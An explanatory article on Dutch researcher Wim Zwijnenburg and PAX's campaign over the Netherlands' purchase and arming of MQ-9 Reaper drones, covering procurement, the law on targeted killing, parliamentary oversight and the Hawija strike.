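# Wim Zwijnenburg on European and Dutch armed drones and their oversight

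## Who is Wim Zwijnenburg, and how did the Netherlands come to own Reaper drones?

Wim Zwijnenburg is a Dutch researcher and campaigner who leads the humanitarian disarmament project at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. Humanitarian disarmament is arms control that starts from the harm weapons do to civilians. Since the early 2010s he has argued about how European states buy, arm and use military drones, much of it about his own country. The Dutch government set out in 2011 to buy large, unarmed reconnaissance drones, and in August 2026 one of them flew with practice munitions under its wings.

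### PAX and the European Forum on Armed Drones

PAX, which was still called IKV Pax Christi in 2013, works with people in conflict areas and with citizens at home, and its priority is protecting civilians. It researches drones, encourages public debate about them and presses the Dutch government to state its legal position on armed drones, especially their use in counter-terrorism. It also wants tighter export rules. PAX does not consider drones bad in themselves. It accepts that they can spare their pilots any risk and that crews can strike more accurately when they can see where civilians are.

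PAX also coordinates the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society organisations. Its members unanimously adopted a Call to Action in Brussels on 7 April 2016, and 24 organisations have ratified it, including Amnesty International, Reprieve, Airwars and the International Commission of Jurists. In the Call, which does not demand a ban, the European Forum on Armed Drones (2020) asks European governments to publish their policy and legal position and to keep out of other states' unlawful strikes, including by not supplying data used to find targets. The Forum also asks governments that use armed drones against terrorism to explain case by case whom they target and on what grounds, investigate every alleged unlawful death, give victims access to a court, and control the trade in drone technology more strictly.

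The Open Society Foundations, a grant-making network, has funded PAX's work on drones and ratified the Call. It also worked with the Forum on its own survey of government policies, *Armed Drones in Europe* (2019). Because of these ties, the organizations are not independent sources when they cite one another.

The evidence that Zwijnenburg holds his PAX post in 2026 is somewhat better than the evidence for his other post. ICRC's *Wim Zwijnenburg*, a biography on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Clingendael Spectator's *Wim Zwijnenburg*, an author page at a Dutch foreign policy magazine, list both posts but are undated. Arab Reform Initiative's *Wim Zwijnenburg* also lists the PAX post, and it must date from 2023 or later because it includes a prize from that year. New Lines' *Wim Zwijnenburg*, his page at an American magazine, lists only the PAX post, next to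 an investigation he co-wrote of the smoke over Tehran after Israeli strikes on oil depots. Like that investigation, the rest of his work is about the environmental damage of war. He has done field work in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, and has long contributed to Bellingcat, a collective that investigates conflicts from public sources.

### The aircraft

The Dutch debate concerns medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, unmanned aircraft that can fly for about a day and can often carry weapons. The smaller drones in Dutch service raised far less concern. Soldiers launch the RQ-11 Raven on the spot for flights of an hour and a half, and the ScanEagle can fly for a little over sixteen hours, according to *Drones achter de dijken* ("Drones behind the dykes"), a PAX survey of Dutch party positions by Foeke Postma and Zwijnenburg (2017).

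The MQ-9 Reaper, made by the American company General Atomics, is much larger. It can stay in the air for up to 27 hours, climb to about 15,000 metres and reach about 440 kilometres an hour, which is slow for a military aircraft, according to Hạo Thiên's *Netherlands tests MQ-9 Reaper weapon-carrying drone*. Defense Mirror's *Dutch MQ-9A Reaper Fleet to Receive Tactical Upgrades* reports that it can carry about 1,750 kilograms of equipment, of which about 1,360 can hang outside the fuselage. It usually carries sensors: a camera that sends live video, a radar that images the ground and picks out moving vehicles, and receivers that detect other radars.

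A pilot steers the aircraft from a ground control station, where a sensor operator works the camera and, for a laser-guided weapon, holds the laser on the target. Their commands travel by direct radio link near the airfield and by satellite beyond the horizon, so the crew can sit in another country. Much of the flying is automatic, but people decide whether to use a weapon. The Dutch defence ministry insisted in 2026 that military personnel in the ground station make that decision in all cases, in a statement quoted in MiGFlug's *The Dutch Reaper Just Flew Armed for the First Time* (2026).

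Both sides care about the Reaper's endurance. Its crew can watch a house all day, where a fighter jet would pass over it, and can strike the house on the same flight if the aircraft carries missiles. The *Defensie Projectenoverzicht* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Defence's annual overview of large defence projects, describes this combination as a gain in speed and flexibility and as protection for troops on the ground. The Forum's members conclude from the same endurance, together with the low cost and the absence of risk to the crew, that governments will use lethal force sooner.

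### Fifteen years of buying

On 20 September 2006 the Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament that it needed a long-range unmanned aircraft. A study had found that demand for aerial observation would grow, and NATO and the European Union had already made drones a priority. The 2007 cabinet accepted the military case but shelved the project for lack of money, according to the ministry's December 2011 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

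That letter restarted the purchase. By then the forces had only the small Raven drone, because the medium-sized Sperwer had reached the end of its life. The new plan was to buy one "system" of four aircraft with their sensors and ground stations.

The ministry asked for an unarmed aircraft. State Secretary Christophe van der Maat later explained the change of course to parliament, writing that in 2011 "there was no need to arm the aircraft yet", the defence news site C4ISRNET reported. The requirement described how the Dutch meant to use the drone, but still allowed them to buy one that could carry bombs, as the Reaper can. In 2017, Postma and Zwijnenburg noted that ministers kept stressing the unarmed purpose of an aircraft designed to carry weapons, but never quite ruled out arming it. They wanted the debate about weapons before the purchase, so that parliament would not be presented with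 a decision already made.

Defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert reported on the market survey in a letter of 21 November 2013 (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)*, 2013). In January 2014 she answered written questions from members of the defence committee (Tweede Kamer, *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)*, 2014). She told the House that only the Reaper met every requirement (Hennis-Plasschaert, 2014). The losing candidate was the Israeli Heron TP, according to Shephard Media's *Netherlands upgrades MQ-9A Reaper fleet*.

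In February 2015 the US State Department cleared the sale of four aircraft and four ground stations, with training and three years of support, for an estimated $339 million. Dutch personnel arrived at an air base in New Mexico that month to train. But money ran short again, and while drawing up the 2016 defence budget the government postponed the project until 2022. The minister defended this decision in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)* (2016) after the committee asked about leasing drones instead.

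In early 2017, Postma and Zwijnenburg predicted that tension with Russia, the war against Islamic State and the American election would give the ministry room to speed up the delayed purchase, and perhaps to arm the drones. Both happened. The government announced the purchase in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Onbemande vliegtuigen (UAV)* (2018) and placed the order that year.

General Atomics handed over the first Reaper in California on 7 July 2021. At the time, Jennings wrote in *GA-ASI delivers first Reaper for the Netherlands* that the Dutch would not arm it. Flights began from the Dutch Caribbean island of Curaçao in April 2022, and crews had logged more than 500 hours by the end of August, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *State Secretary Van der Maat conducts Reaper flight over American desert* (2022). The drones now belong to 306 Squadron at Leeuwarden Air Base, in the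 northern Netherlands. The air force has also flown them from Romania for NATO since April 2024, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Unmanned MQ-9 Reaper flies for the first time in Dutch airspace*.

The Netherlands ordered four more Reapers as part of the rearmament that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The cabinet announced that it wanted them in its defence white paper of June 2022, and learned that same month that the Americans were about to stop producing this version, the MQ-9A. Van der Maat defended the choice of the older model in a committee debate on 4 July, recorded verbatim in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2022). He argued that the MQ-9A had flown more than five million hours and that France, Italy and Spain used it too. The newer MQ-9B would have required a second simulator, a second training course and changes to the ground stations. Defence Minister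 Kajsa Ollongren added that eight aircraft could cover two missions at once, while four could cover only one.

Van der Maat told the committee that the new drones could carry weapons but would not do so at that moment. Ollongren promised a separate proposal, which followed in May 2023. That July, the ministry signed the contract for the extra aircraft with the American government. Barton (2026), in *Netherlands flies armed MQ-9A for first time*, counts eight Dutch Reapers.

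### One strike, two bodies of law

Unarmed drones raise questions about privacy and about who receives the images, while armed drones raise the question of when a state may use them to kill. Most of the dispute is about targeted killing, the planned killing of a chosen person, outside formal war zones. Chatham House (2021) called this practice highly contentious.

International humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, which means fighting between states, or fighting of some intensity between a state and an organised armed group. It allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, even when those fighters pose no immediate threat. Soldiers may not target civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They must take precautions, and they must call off an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military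 advantage.

Human rights law protects the right to life in both peace and war. During an armed conflict, courts read it together with humanitarian law, but outside one it applies alone and is far stricter. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Netherlands, a state may kill only when absolutely necessary, for instance to save someone from an attack. If the police can arrest a person instead of killing them, they must do so. Lawyers still dispute how far the Convention applies when a state kills from the air outside its own borders.

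Whether a drone strike is lawful can depend on whether there is an armed conflict. For example, a drone crew could be following the commander of an armed group as he drives along an empty road with his brother, a shopkeeper. If the commander is a fighter in an armed conflict with the crew's state, the crew may fire, provided that the brother's death would not be excessive compared with what killing the commander would achieve. Without an armed conflict, the commander is a suspect. Driving a car threatens nobody's life, and a roadblock might stop him, so a missile strike would kill both men unlawfully, even if everything the crew believed about him was true. The state could hope to justify the strike only if he was about to kill and nobody could stop him in any other way.

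Much depends on whether an armed conflict exists and how far it extends. A government that wants fewer limits on its strikes will argue that its war with a group extends to wherever the members go. Critics answer that the presence of a few suspects in a peaceful country does not create an armed conflict there. Postma and Zwijnenburg describe the American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia as taking place in countries where there was officially no war. That is too simple for Yemen and Somalia, which had armed conflicts of their own, so the legality of each strike there has to be argued separately. Whichever body of law governs the killing, a state also needs a legal ground for using force on foreign soil: the other state's consent, self-defence or a mandate from the UN Security Council.

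### What parliament hears, and what it can stop

Dutch members of parliament deal with a drone first as a purchase and later, perhaps, as part of a mission. The rules differ.

For equipment projects above 50 million euros (25 million until 2024), the ministry follows a fixed procedure of letters to parliament. The A-letter states a military need and the B-letter reports on the options. A C-letter follows only if something still has to be developed. The D-letter names the product and the supplier, and the ministry signs the contract after parliament has dealt with it. For the first Reapers, the A-letter dates from 2011, the B-letter from 2013 and the D-letter from 2018, so parliament had years to ask questions and debate motions.

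Projects between 50 and 250 million euros move faster. The state secretary usually hands them to officials after the A-letter, and the House then follows them only through the budget and the annual overview. The purchase of weapons for the Reapers followed this process. Since 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Defence has also made less information public, putting numbers, timelines and budgets that could reveal the readiness of the forces in a confidential annex for parliament. The published figure for enlarging the Reaper fleet is a range, from 250 million to one billion euros.

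None of these letters is a request for permission. Parliament's power of consent lies in the budget, as the four extra Reapers show. The cabinet wanted to bring forward a combined 1.1 billion euros in commitments for the drones and six F-35 fighters, and had to amend that year's budget to do so. Ollongren acknowledged that it neither would nor could go ahead without the House. The committee debated the plan ten days after the cabinet's letter. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party objected that this left no time for a hearing, and wanted to wait for the ordinary budget in September. A majority can refuse the money, but approving it does not set rules for how the forces may use the weapon.

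Article 100 of the Dutch constitution obliges the government to inform parliament before it sends the armed forces abroad to maintain or promote the international legal order. The government does this in an article 100 letter, which covers matters such as the mission's purpose, legal basis and risks. If compelling reasons prevent advance notice, it may inform parliament afterwards. The duty does not apply to defending the Netherlands or its allies.

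The government makes this decision too. The constitution requires parliament's prior approval for a declaration of war, but article 100 does not require it for sending troops on a mission. Parliament can question ministers, debate the letter and pass motions, and a cabinet will hesitate to send troops against the wishes of a majority, because that majority could bring it down. A member who objects to armed drones on a particular mission can ask for conditions, which the minister may accept or decline.

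## What did Zwijnenburg want settled before the Netherlands armed its drones?

Before the Netherlands armed any drone, Zwijnenburg wanted the government to settle where and under what law it would use armed drones to kill, who would be responsible, and how anyone would check the results. In his view, leaving these rules until a specific mission would be too late. He did not ask for a total ban on armed drones.

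Zwijnenburg wrote only some of these demands himself. He and a colleague wrote the 2011 report that explains the reasoning most fully. In 2014, PAX issued a list of conditions with him as the contact. He wrote a 2020 newspaper article alone. PAX's 2022 briefing names no author.

### Why he expected drones to make force easier

In their 2011 report *Onbemand maakt onbemind?* ("Unmanned makes unloved?"), Cor Oudes and Wim Zwijnenburg of IKV Pax Christi asked whether drones and robots protect civilians in war zones or put them in more danger. The report appeared just after the cabinet had decided to buy four reconnaissance drones.

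Their argument starts with Western voters, who tolerate few military deaths. The danger to a country's own soldiers has therefore become one of the main considerations when a government decides whether to send them. Drones remove the danger to the pilot, which gives the government one less reason to hold back. In 2011 they were also cheaper than crewed aircraft.

Oudes and Zwijnenburg did not think greater accuracy would make up for this. They pointed out that laser-guided bombs led air forces to attack targets they would have avoided with ordinary bombs for fear of killing civilians. The number of targets grew, more of them were close to homes, and the intelligence was wrong as often as before. If one target in twenty is a mistake, for example, an air force that goes from 100 strikes to 300 makes fifteen mistakes instead of five. Those mistakes kill fewer people in total only if each one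 kills less than a third as many as before.

The two authors wrote that civilian deaths could rise in this way, not that they had risen. Estimates for Pakistan ranged from one civilian in every three people killed to fifty civilians for every militant. The authors added that even a reliable count would not have settled the matter, because someone would still have to compare drones with crewed aircraft.

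They treated killings outside war zones as a separate subject, because a state can also carry those out by other means. But they thought the United States had resorted to such killings more readily in Pakistan because drones had no crew. Marjan Lucas, who ran IKV Pax Christi's Pakistan programme, told them that Pakistan would never have allowed foreign crewed aircraft over its territory but tolerated drones as a temporary evil.

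Zwijnenburg also feared that other states would copy the Americans. Crisis Group's *Unmanned and Dangerous* (2012) argued that drone killings were stretching the law to breaking point. Dozens of countries already had military drones, and each could cite the American strikes as a precedent. *Drones Make War Too Tempting* (2013), a Dutch commentary reposted by Watching America, found the same warning in the advice of the CAVV, the government's advisory committee on international law.

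In a 2013 radio documentary, Zwijnenburg said that a technical solution is easier than a political or diplomatic one and that drone warfare escapes democratic control, according to a summary in *Onbemande Oorlog* (2013), a notice from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies.

In 2011 Zwijnenburg and Oudes accepted that unarmed drones could help soldiers tell fighters from civilians, provided that analysts could interpret the images and check them against other sources. They were negative about armed drones, and they expected that owning unarmed drones would make it easier for a country to move on to armed ones. They also noted that people on the ground cannot tell the two apart, so the sound of any drone means to them that a missile could hit at any moment.

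### The conditions of 2014

In April 2014 foreign minister Frans Timmermans was due to discuss armed drones with the foreign affairs committee of the Tweede Kamer, and PAX sent the members its recommendations. PAX's *Policy brief Bewapende Drones* (2014) opposed buying armed drones, or drones that the forces could arm later, unless the government met three conditions.

The words "or could arm later" covered the Reaper, which PAX thought the government would very likely arm fairly soon. PAX had some reason to think so, since Klapwijk and Meerveld (2012) had written in the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator* that the forces did not need armed drones for the time being, but that the aircraft they bought had to be able to carry weapons in the future.

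PAX's conditions were these:

- Parliament must have a right of consent when the government buys armed drones or arms the ones it has.
- Whenever the forces use an armed drone, they must have conclusive information about the target. Intercepted signals are not enough, and someone must verify the target on the ground.
- The drone must add something to a mission and have a clear role in it. The forces must not use it as a weapon on its own, because its constant presence would frighten civilians, as it had in Pakistan and Yemen.

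The right of consent would have been a new power, going beyond parliament's control of the budget.

PAX justified the second condition by citing press reports from February 2014 that the Americans were choosing targets from telephone signals alone. A signal locates a phone, but someone other than its owner may be carrying it. The condition is stricter than the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not always require a witness nearby. It would have ruled out many strikes in countries where the Netherlands had neither troops nor trusted partners, the strikes that worried PAX most. But it would also have ruled out some attacks in an ordinary war, such as one on a missile launcher far behind the front.

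The last two conditions are about how the drones are used, so a government signing a contract could only have promised to follow them. PAX therefore also asked for general rules. It wanted the government to explain why Dutch and NATO operations needed armed drones at all, who would decide on their use and bear responsibility for it, and how the forces would evaluate a strike during and after the operation.

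Oudes and Zwijnenburg had already asked in their 2011 report who is responsible when a drone crew fires at the request of troops on the ground, the crew's commander or the commander who asked for the strike. They also cited two Dutch researchers, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, who thought it unreasonable to hold operators responsible because they cannot check the computer-processed information they act on.

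PAX also asked for a long-term plan, or "roadmap", for the role of armed drones and other military robots, because it did not know what the ministry intended for the next twenty to thirty years. The American forces had published such a plan, but the only Dutch one, from 2009, covered ground robots. With a roadmap, members of parliament could have debated the direction before a particular aircraft was up for purchase. PAX's other requests included a review of export controls and work on an EU common position.

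### Dutch intelligence and other countries' strikes

An unarmed Dutch drone can still contribute to a killing if the Netherlands passes its images to an ally that uses them to carry out a strike. PAX mentioned a Turkish attack on Kurds that relied on information from American Predator drones. The victims turned out to be smugglers, not members of the Kurdish armed group PKK.

The Tweede Kamer had already adopted a motion to prevent this. In it, Van Bommel (2013) called on the government to share intelligence only on the explicit condition that it not be used for illegal targeted killings. PAX supported the motion but could not see how the government would enforce it, and asked for a letter explaining how. The question was urgent because Dutch troops were then on a mission in Mali.

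On 8 March 2014 the newspaper *NRC* published an article about the use of data from Burum, a Dutch interception site, against pirates and terrorists. PAX cited the article as showing that the United States had used Dutch intelligence for its drone programme in Somalia. PAX demanded that the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, stop sharing intelligence with the Americans while there was any chance they would use it for drone strikes in Somalia. It also wanted the government to examine whether its intelligence partners respected human rights, and to end the cooperation if they did not.

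PAX was more certain about Somalia than its allies in parliament. In *Motie van het lid Jasper van Dijk*, Van Dijk (2014) wrote only of indications that the Americans might have used Dutch intelligence in this way, and wanted clarity. The CTIVD, which reviews the intelligence services, investigated two MIVD operations in support of the anti-piracy missions off Somalia. It concluded in its *Toezichtsrapport inzake twee operaties die door de MIVD zijn uitgevoerd* that the MIVD had lawfully used its power to select intercepted communications. That finding is about how the Dutch obtained their information, which an ally could still misuse.

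PAX and the government also disagreed about what counts as taking part in a violation. PAX held that a state breaks its own obligations if it supplies intelligence to a country that then uses it to violate human rights. Members of the Socialist Party said in written questions published by the Tweede Kamer that the defence minister had told a committee that sharing such intelligence did not amount to cooperating in the violation. They had the impression that the government was not carrying out Van Bommel's motion. Under international law, the helping state's responsibility depends largely on what it knew. A condition has little value if nobody checks it, because a state that never asks what became of its information can more easily say that it did not know.

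The CTIVD came closer to addressing this problem in August 2016 with its *Toezichtsrapport over bijdragen van de MIVD aan targeting*. The report examined how the MIVD had contributed to the choice of targets in Afghanistan and in the campaign against Islamic State, what information it gave foreign services, and how those services and coalitions used that information. Zwijnenburg later called this report and the CAVV's advice a good start.

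A year later, members of parliament were still uneasy. In *Motie van de leden Van Ojik en Ploumen*, Van Ojik and Ploumen (2017) cited reports that France, Britain and the United States were deliberately killing selected Islamic State fighters, and noted that the cabinet apparently had no information of its own about this. They asked it to find out within the coalition whether anyone was breaching the Geneva Conventions.

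### From a refusal to a call for rules

By January 2020 the Netherlands had already ordered its Reapers, so refusing to buy them no longer made sense. The Americans had just killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani with a Reaper, and that same weekend an Emirati drone killed dozens of recruits in Libya. Zwijnenburg took the occasion to write an article for the newspaper *Trouw*, and PAX published it in English.

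In it, he conceded that the law of war is clear enough about lethal force in regular wars, but he saw a gap in other situations. The United States, Israel, Britain and France were prepared to carry out drone attacks outside regular wars that they would not have carried out by other means, and none of them would say where the limits were. He therefore asked the Netherlands to settle on a legal framework for force on and off the battlefield, and on how remote warfare would fit into its armed forces, before it armed its Reapers.

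This argument is narrower than the one from 2011, and better. People can accept that a government should say whether it would kill a suspect in a country at peace without proof that every armed drone is harmful. But a legal framework is a weaker safeguard than the 2014 conditions, because a government could publish one that gave parliament no right of consent and allowed strikes based on signals alone.

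In a briefing for a defence debate on 10 February 2022, PAX (2022) called for a political debate on what role drones could and should have in the armed forces before the Netherlands armed any. It also asked the government for a vision of that role, much as it had asked for a roadmap eight years earlier, and for a clearer position on lethal force under the law of war and human rights law. PAX had previously wanted parliament to have a right of consent, but now asked only for a debate, and it no longer mentioned verification on the ground. It may not have dropped either demand, since drones took up one paragraph of a two-page briefing on the whole of defence policy. But a minister could meet much of what that paragraph asked for by attending a debate and writing a letter.

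Two months later the House was about to vote on a motion on arming the Reapers. According to IRW, Utrecht University's research programme on remote warfare, Zwijnenburg and Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University argued in *NRC* and *de Volkskrant* that week that armed drones would lead to more war and more civilian harm. Two other researchers complained in the newspaper *Het Parool* that nobody in the political process was asking where the drones would fly or how the forces would stay within international law, as summarised in IRW's *Armed drones are not some kind of superweapon* (2022). Zwijnenburg similarly asks who is giving direction to the drone debate in the subtitle of "Fear the Reaper", his undated opinion piece for Clingendael Spectator.

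### Is the drone to blame?

The claim that drones lower the threshold for using force is hard to test, because it requires knowing which strikes a government would have ordered without drones, and governments rarely publish the attacks they decided against. Zwijnenburg wrote that four countries were making attacks they would otherwise not have made, but he gave no example of officials weighing the alternatives.

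Gould and Zoetbrood (2020), in *Meer Drones, meer oorlog* ("More drones, more war"), cited figures from the human rights organisation Reprieve that the United States killed 1,147 people between 2002 and 2014 while targeting 41 men. If the figures are right, the Americans kept firing after repeated failures, which suggests that they had little to lose from a strike. It does not show that they would have stopped if they had had to send pilots. Reprieve, an ally of PAX in the drone forum, is also not a neutral source here.

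Defence analysts reply that people cause the harm. In HCSS's *De Drones hebben het (weer) gedaan* (2019) ("The drones did it (again)"), Patrick Bolder pointed out that a human decided on every targeted killing. He added that unmanned aircraft can reduce casualties, because reconnaissance leads to better decisions. HCSS was studying military uses of unmanned systems for the defence ministry at the time. In *Vragen van de leden Van Esch en Van Raan* (2021), a set of answers to parliament, State Secretary Visser similarly said that firing a weapon from an MQ-9 is technically no different from firing it from any other aircraft.

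Both statements are true, but neither answers Zwijnenburg, who knows that a person decides but fears that the person will decide differently when no pilot can die. The Danish philosopher Dige (2018), in *Dronedrab og etik*, rejects the analysts' distinction. He argues that the moral problems of targeted drone killings come from features that define drone warfare, so one cannot set them aside as misuse of a neutral tool.

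A more serious difficulty for Zwijnenburg is that drones are not as new as they look. In the lecture *Killer Robots & Just Another Weapon*, Osinga (2019), an air commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, places them in a development that began with guided bombs and continued with weapons fired from ever further away. Oudes and Zwijnenburg had themselves noted that NATO's pilots stayed above 15,000 feet over Kosovo to limit the danger. Even researchers who share their concern do not confine it to drones. In *In een 'schone oorlog' vloeit net zo goed bloed* ("In a 'clean war' blood is still spilt"), Demmers and Snetselaar (2019) wrote that remote warfare lowers the threshold when discussing the mission in Iraq and Syria, where the Dutch had bombed from crewed F-16s.

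Whether a drone makes a strike more likely therefore depends largely on what the government would do without it. If it would send a jet against an enemy with hardly any air defences, the drone spares its pilots little danger and should change few decisions. If the alternative is a commando raid, or nothing because the other country would refuse crewed aircraft, the drone could well be the reason the strike happens. So the threshold argument is most convincing outside regular wars, where Zwijnenburg placed the legal gap in 2020. It is a weak reason to keep missiles off a Reaper that supports Dutch troops in an acknowledged war.

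### Hawija

The Dutch air force's worst recent case of civilian harm involved piloted aircraft rather than armed drones. On 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosion was far larger than the coalition against Islamic State had calculated, and it killed more than 70 people, as member of parliament Salima Belhaj recalled in a Tweede Kamer debate. The Dutch public did not learn that its air force was responsible until four years later.

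Defenders of the Reaper can draw two lessons from this. The first is that a crewed jet in a recognised armed conflict can kill as many civilians as any drone. The second is that better observation might have prevented the disaster, which *NRC* and the broadcaster NOS traced partly to a shortage of drones that had left the coalition with inadequate information. *Motie van het lid Stoffer c.s.* (Stoffer, 2020) called for investment in Dutch intelligence as a way to prevent innocent deaths, and Visser later cited it in defence of the Reaper.

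Gould and Zoetbrood rejected the idea that more drones were the answer. They wrote that analysts sometimes cannot tell from the images whether a man is holding a gun or a shovel, and that the Americans had killed many civilians despite having plenty of drones. They were right that cameras have limits, and in Hawija a camera could not have revealed how much explosive was in the factory. But it might have revealed how many families lived nearby, so their objection does not show that a drone would have been useless there, and an unarmed one would have been enough.

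Zwijnenburg sees Hawija as confirming what he and Oudes had written about precision bombs. The pilots hit the right building. The coalition trusted its calculations enough to bomb a factory close to people's homes, and accuracy did not help when those calculations proved wrong. The case offers much less evidence about the threshold for using force, because the pilots already faced little danger and the Netherlands had joined the war openly.

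It most directly supports PAX's demand for evaluation after a strike. In its 2022 briefing, PAX asked the government to let civilians report harm, including in the Netherlands, build up its own capacity to investigate, set up a generous scheme of voluntary payments to victims, and publish information about casualties promptly. These proposals apply equally to F-16s and Reapers. Parliament was still debating the subject in May 2025, after the Sorgdrager commission had reported on Hawija. *Motie van het lid Nordkamp c.s.* (Nordkamp, 2025) stated that it had taken too long to establish whether civilians had died and how many, and asked the cabinet to involve aid groups, other local organisations and journalists from then on.

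## How did the Dutch parliament and government answer?

In May 2022, a majority of the Tweede Kamer backed arming the Reaper, and three weeks later the cabinet announced that it would. The government never accepted that drones needed separate rules. It told parliament which law applied to them and planned to decide most other questions for each mission.

### What the parties thought in 2017

Zwijnenburg could have predicted much of that vote, because he and Foeke Postma had already surveyed the views of ten parties. Their survey, *Drones achter de dijken*, came out in February 2017, a month before a general election. The Socialist Party, Labour (PvdA) and the green party GroenLinks gave interviews. The conservative-liberal VVD, the progressive-liberal D66, the orthodox Protestant SGP and the Party for the Animals answered in writing. The Christian Democrats (CDA), the ChristenUnie and Geert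 Wilders's PVV did not reply, so Postma and Zwijnenburg worked out their positions from debates and votes.

Some survey questions were leading. One asked the parties to respond to the statement that some countries were acting irresponsibly by carrying out more and more extrajudicial executions without accountability. Few politicians would disagree with that in writing, so the survey is better evidence of what the parties thought about buying and arming Reapers than of how concerned they were about targeted killing.

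No party opposed unarmed Reapers on principle, but the parties disagreed about arming them. The Socialist Party wanted a moratorium on armed drones. Labour told the interviewers that it opposed arming, although it had earlier voted against a Socialist motion not to buy armed drones. GroenLinks wanted a clear policy first. D66 had no objection in principle but seemed to prefer a European drone. The VVD saw no problem with weapons, and the PVV wanted them immediately. Postma and Zwijnenburg also counted the CDA among the supporters, because it had backed what they called a PVV motion to buy and arm the Reaper. In their account of the CDA's votes, however, they described that motion only as a request for the cost of arming the drone.

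The VVD contradicted PAX most directly. It saw no need for the government to clarify its plans for weapons before buying the aircraft, as long as the armed forces could easily add weapons later.

Parliament debated the weapons only after the government had bought the aircraft, as Postma and Zwijnenburg had feared. The House could still have rejected the weapons, but the purchase made arming a much smaller step, because members only had to decide whether to add bombs and missiles to aircraft the country already owned.

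### From a question to a decision

Four parties took the first step in parliament on 7 November 2019. In *Motie van het lid Bosman c.s.* (2019), Bosman, Van Helvert and colleagues asked the government to tell the House whether it needed to change the original requirement in order to arm the Reaper. The House adopted the motion. The Dutch Ministry of Defence replied on 31 January 2020, the same month that Zwijnenburg called in *Trouw* for a legal framework before any arming. The ministry saw operational advantages in arming the drone and said it was studying the options and costs. In 2021, State Secretary Visser told members that arming was not yet part of the defence plans, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021).

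The House returned to the subject on 21 April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Valstar, Boswijk and colleagues proposed in *Motie van het lid Valstar c.s.* (2022) that the House support arming the Reaper if the ministry saw a military need for it.

A competing motion came much closer to what Zwijnenburg wanted. *Motie van het lid Hammelburg c.s.* (2022), by Hammelburg, Van Dijk and Piri, asked the government to produce ethical and legal frameworks before it armed the drones. Hammelburg, of D66, wanted the drones armed as soon as possible, but with the right legal safeguards. Defence minister Ollongren asked him to postpone the motion because the cabinet still had to respond to a report on autonomous weapons by the AIV, its advisory council on international affairs. He agreed, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Hoofdlijnen Defensiebeleid* (2022).

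On 10 May the House voted on whether to arm the Reaper, but not on the conditions. It adopted Valstar's motion with the support of the VVD, D66, the CDA, the ChristenUnie, the SGP, the PVV and several smaller groups (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Hoofdlijnen Defensiebeleid*, 2022). Labour, GroenLinks, the Socialists, the Party for the Animals, Volt, DENK and BIJ1 voted against. D66 voted for the motion before it had the frameworks it was asking for.

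The cabinet announced the investment in weapons in its defence white paper of 1 June. But when it asked parliament on 24 June for money to buy four more Reapers quickly, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16* (2022) described them as unmanned reconnaissance aircraft.

On 12 July Ruud Koole, a Labour member of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, asked the government to confirm that ordering the drones would not prejudge the decision on arming them. He did not want anyone to say later that senators who approved the drones had also approved the weapons. Van Apeldoorn of the Socialist Party replied that the white paper already announced the arming without reservation, so the intention was plain. Moonen of D66 thought Van Apeldoorn was reading too much into the white paper, since it also described the drones as a means of surveillance and gathering information. The exchange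 is in the Eerste Kamer's *Suppletoire begrotingen Defensie en Defensiematerieelbegrotingsfonds 2022*.

Koole had reason to worry, because the ministry did not keep the extra aircraft and the weapons as separate as he wanted. Ten months later, it presented the weapons as their own project, which covered the munitions, training and storage. But the technical changes that let the aircraft carry and fire the weapons were part of the project to enlarge and strengthen the Reaper fleet, though the senators may not have voted money for those changes in July 2022.

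### The letter of 23 May 2023

State Secretary Van der Maat set out the need to arm the Reaper in an A-letter, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Materieelprojecten* (2023). His main argument was that the crew of an armed Reaper can act immediately when it finds a target. The crew of an unarmed one has to pass the information to another aircraft or unit, and the target may be gone by the time that arrives. Van der Maat added that the Reaper can operate in areas where the Netherlands has no other weapons, and that it can protect Dutch and allied troops.

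The Dutch Reapers can carry three weapons:

- the GBU-12, a 500-pound laser-guided bomb;
- the GBU-49, a 500-pound bomb with both laser and GPS guidance;
- the AGM-114 R2 Hellfire, a laser-guided missile for targets on the ground.

France already used nearly the same configuration. The Netherlands had developed the software with France, Italy and Spain, so it did not have to pay for that work again. It also had most of the munitions in stock for other aircraft. Van der Maat put the extra investment at between 100 and 250 million euros, with running costs of about half a million a year. He expected a first operational capability in the third quarter of 2025 and full capability by the end of 2028. The number of weapons is secret.

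The officials who advised him to sign the letter wrote in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Nota DMP A-brief project 'Bewapening MQ-9'* (2023) that there were no legal considerations. The note was about a purchase, and buying bombs that the forces already use raises few legal problems. But it also shows that the officials treated arming the Reaper as an order for munitions, whereas Zwijnenburg saw it as the moment to settle when the Netherlands would kill by drone.

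### The case for having no special rules

In July 2013 the CAVV, the government's independent advisory committee on international law, agreed with the government that existing international law was sufficient to regulate armed drones.

This is a strong position. For example, an F-35 and a Reaper can carry the same laser-guided bomb. If both crews have the same information about the same building, the attack is either lawful for both or unlawful for both. A stricter rule for the Reaper would forbid only its crew from striking, even though they can watch the building longer and are better placed to notice a family coming home.

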